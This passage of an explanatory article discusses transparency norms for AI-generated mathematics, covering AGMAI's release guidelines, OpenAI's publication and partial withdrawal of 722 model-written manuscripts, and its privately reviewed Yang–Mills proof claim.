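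AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026, after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving more than 600 replies. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If companies release results anyway, AGMAI wants them to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to search the literature for related ideas, formalize proofs where possible, explain how they chose the problems, and report how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

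None of the steps for the initial release requires a company to check that a theorem answers the question its author had in mind. Publishing the prompts would at least let other people check. The number of attempts also matters, because a longer list of problems usually includes more misstated ones.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. If one in fifty of the problems attempted were easy by mistake, there would be about 80 such problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, which should have removed the trivial ones but could have left some like problem 75.

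OpenAI followed part of the advice. It published some summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and figures on the number of problems attempted, but not the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Without the prompts, a reader cannot tell whether a theorem differs from the published problem because the model misread the problem or because someone at OpenAI had already reworded it. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, complained that OpenAI had ignored the group's central request.

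Public release brought quick corrections. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another fourteen, in some cases to correct claims or clarify assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The sign error was an ordinary mistake in a proof, not a mismatch. Finding mismatches requires people who know each problem's history, and few such people are available to check 372 groups of results. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and considered only seven relevant.

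OpenAI handled a later result very differently. On 26 October it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, but kept the 1,147 pages private. According to Hindustan Times, a "shepherding committee" of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. This may prevent another hasty withdrawal, but it also means very few people can check which question the proof settles.

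OpenAI's claimed proof may not solve the whole Yang–Mills prize problem, which has two parts. One is to prove that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, and the other is to prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. Hindustan Times describes OpenAI's claim as a proof that the theory exists and does not mention a proof of the mass gap. The committee could publish the exact statement of the theorem while it continues to examine the proof, so that outsiders can check whether the theorem covers both parts.
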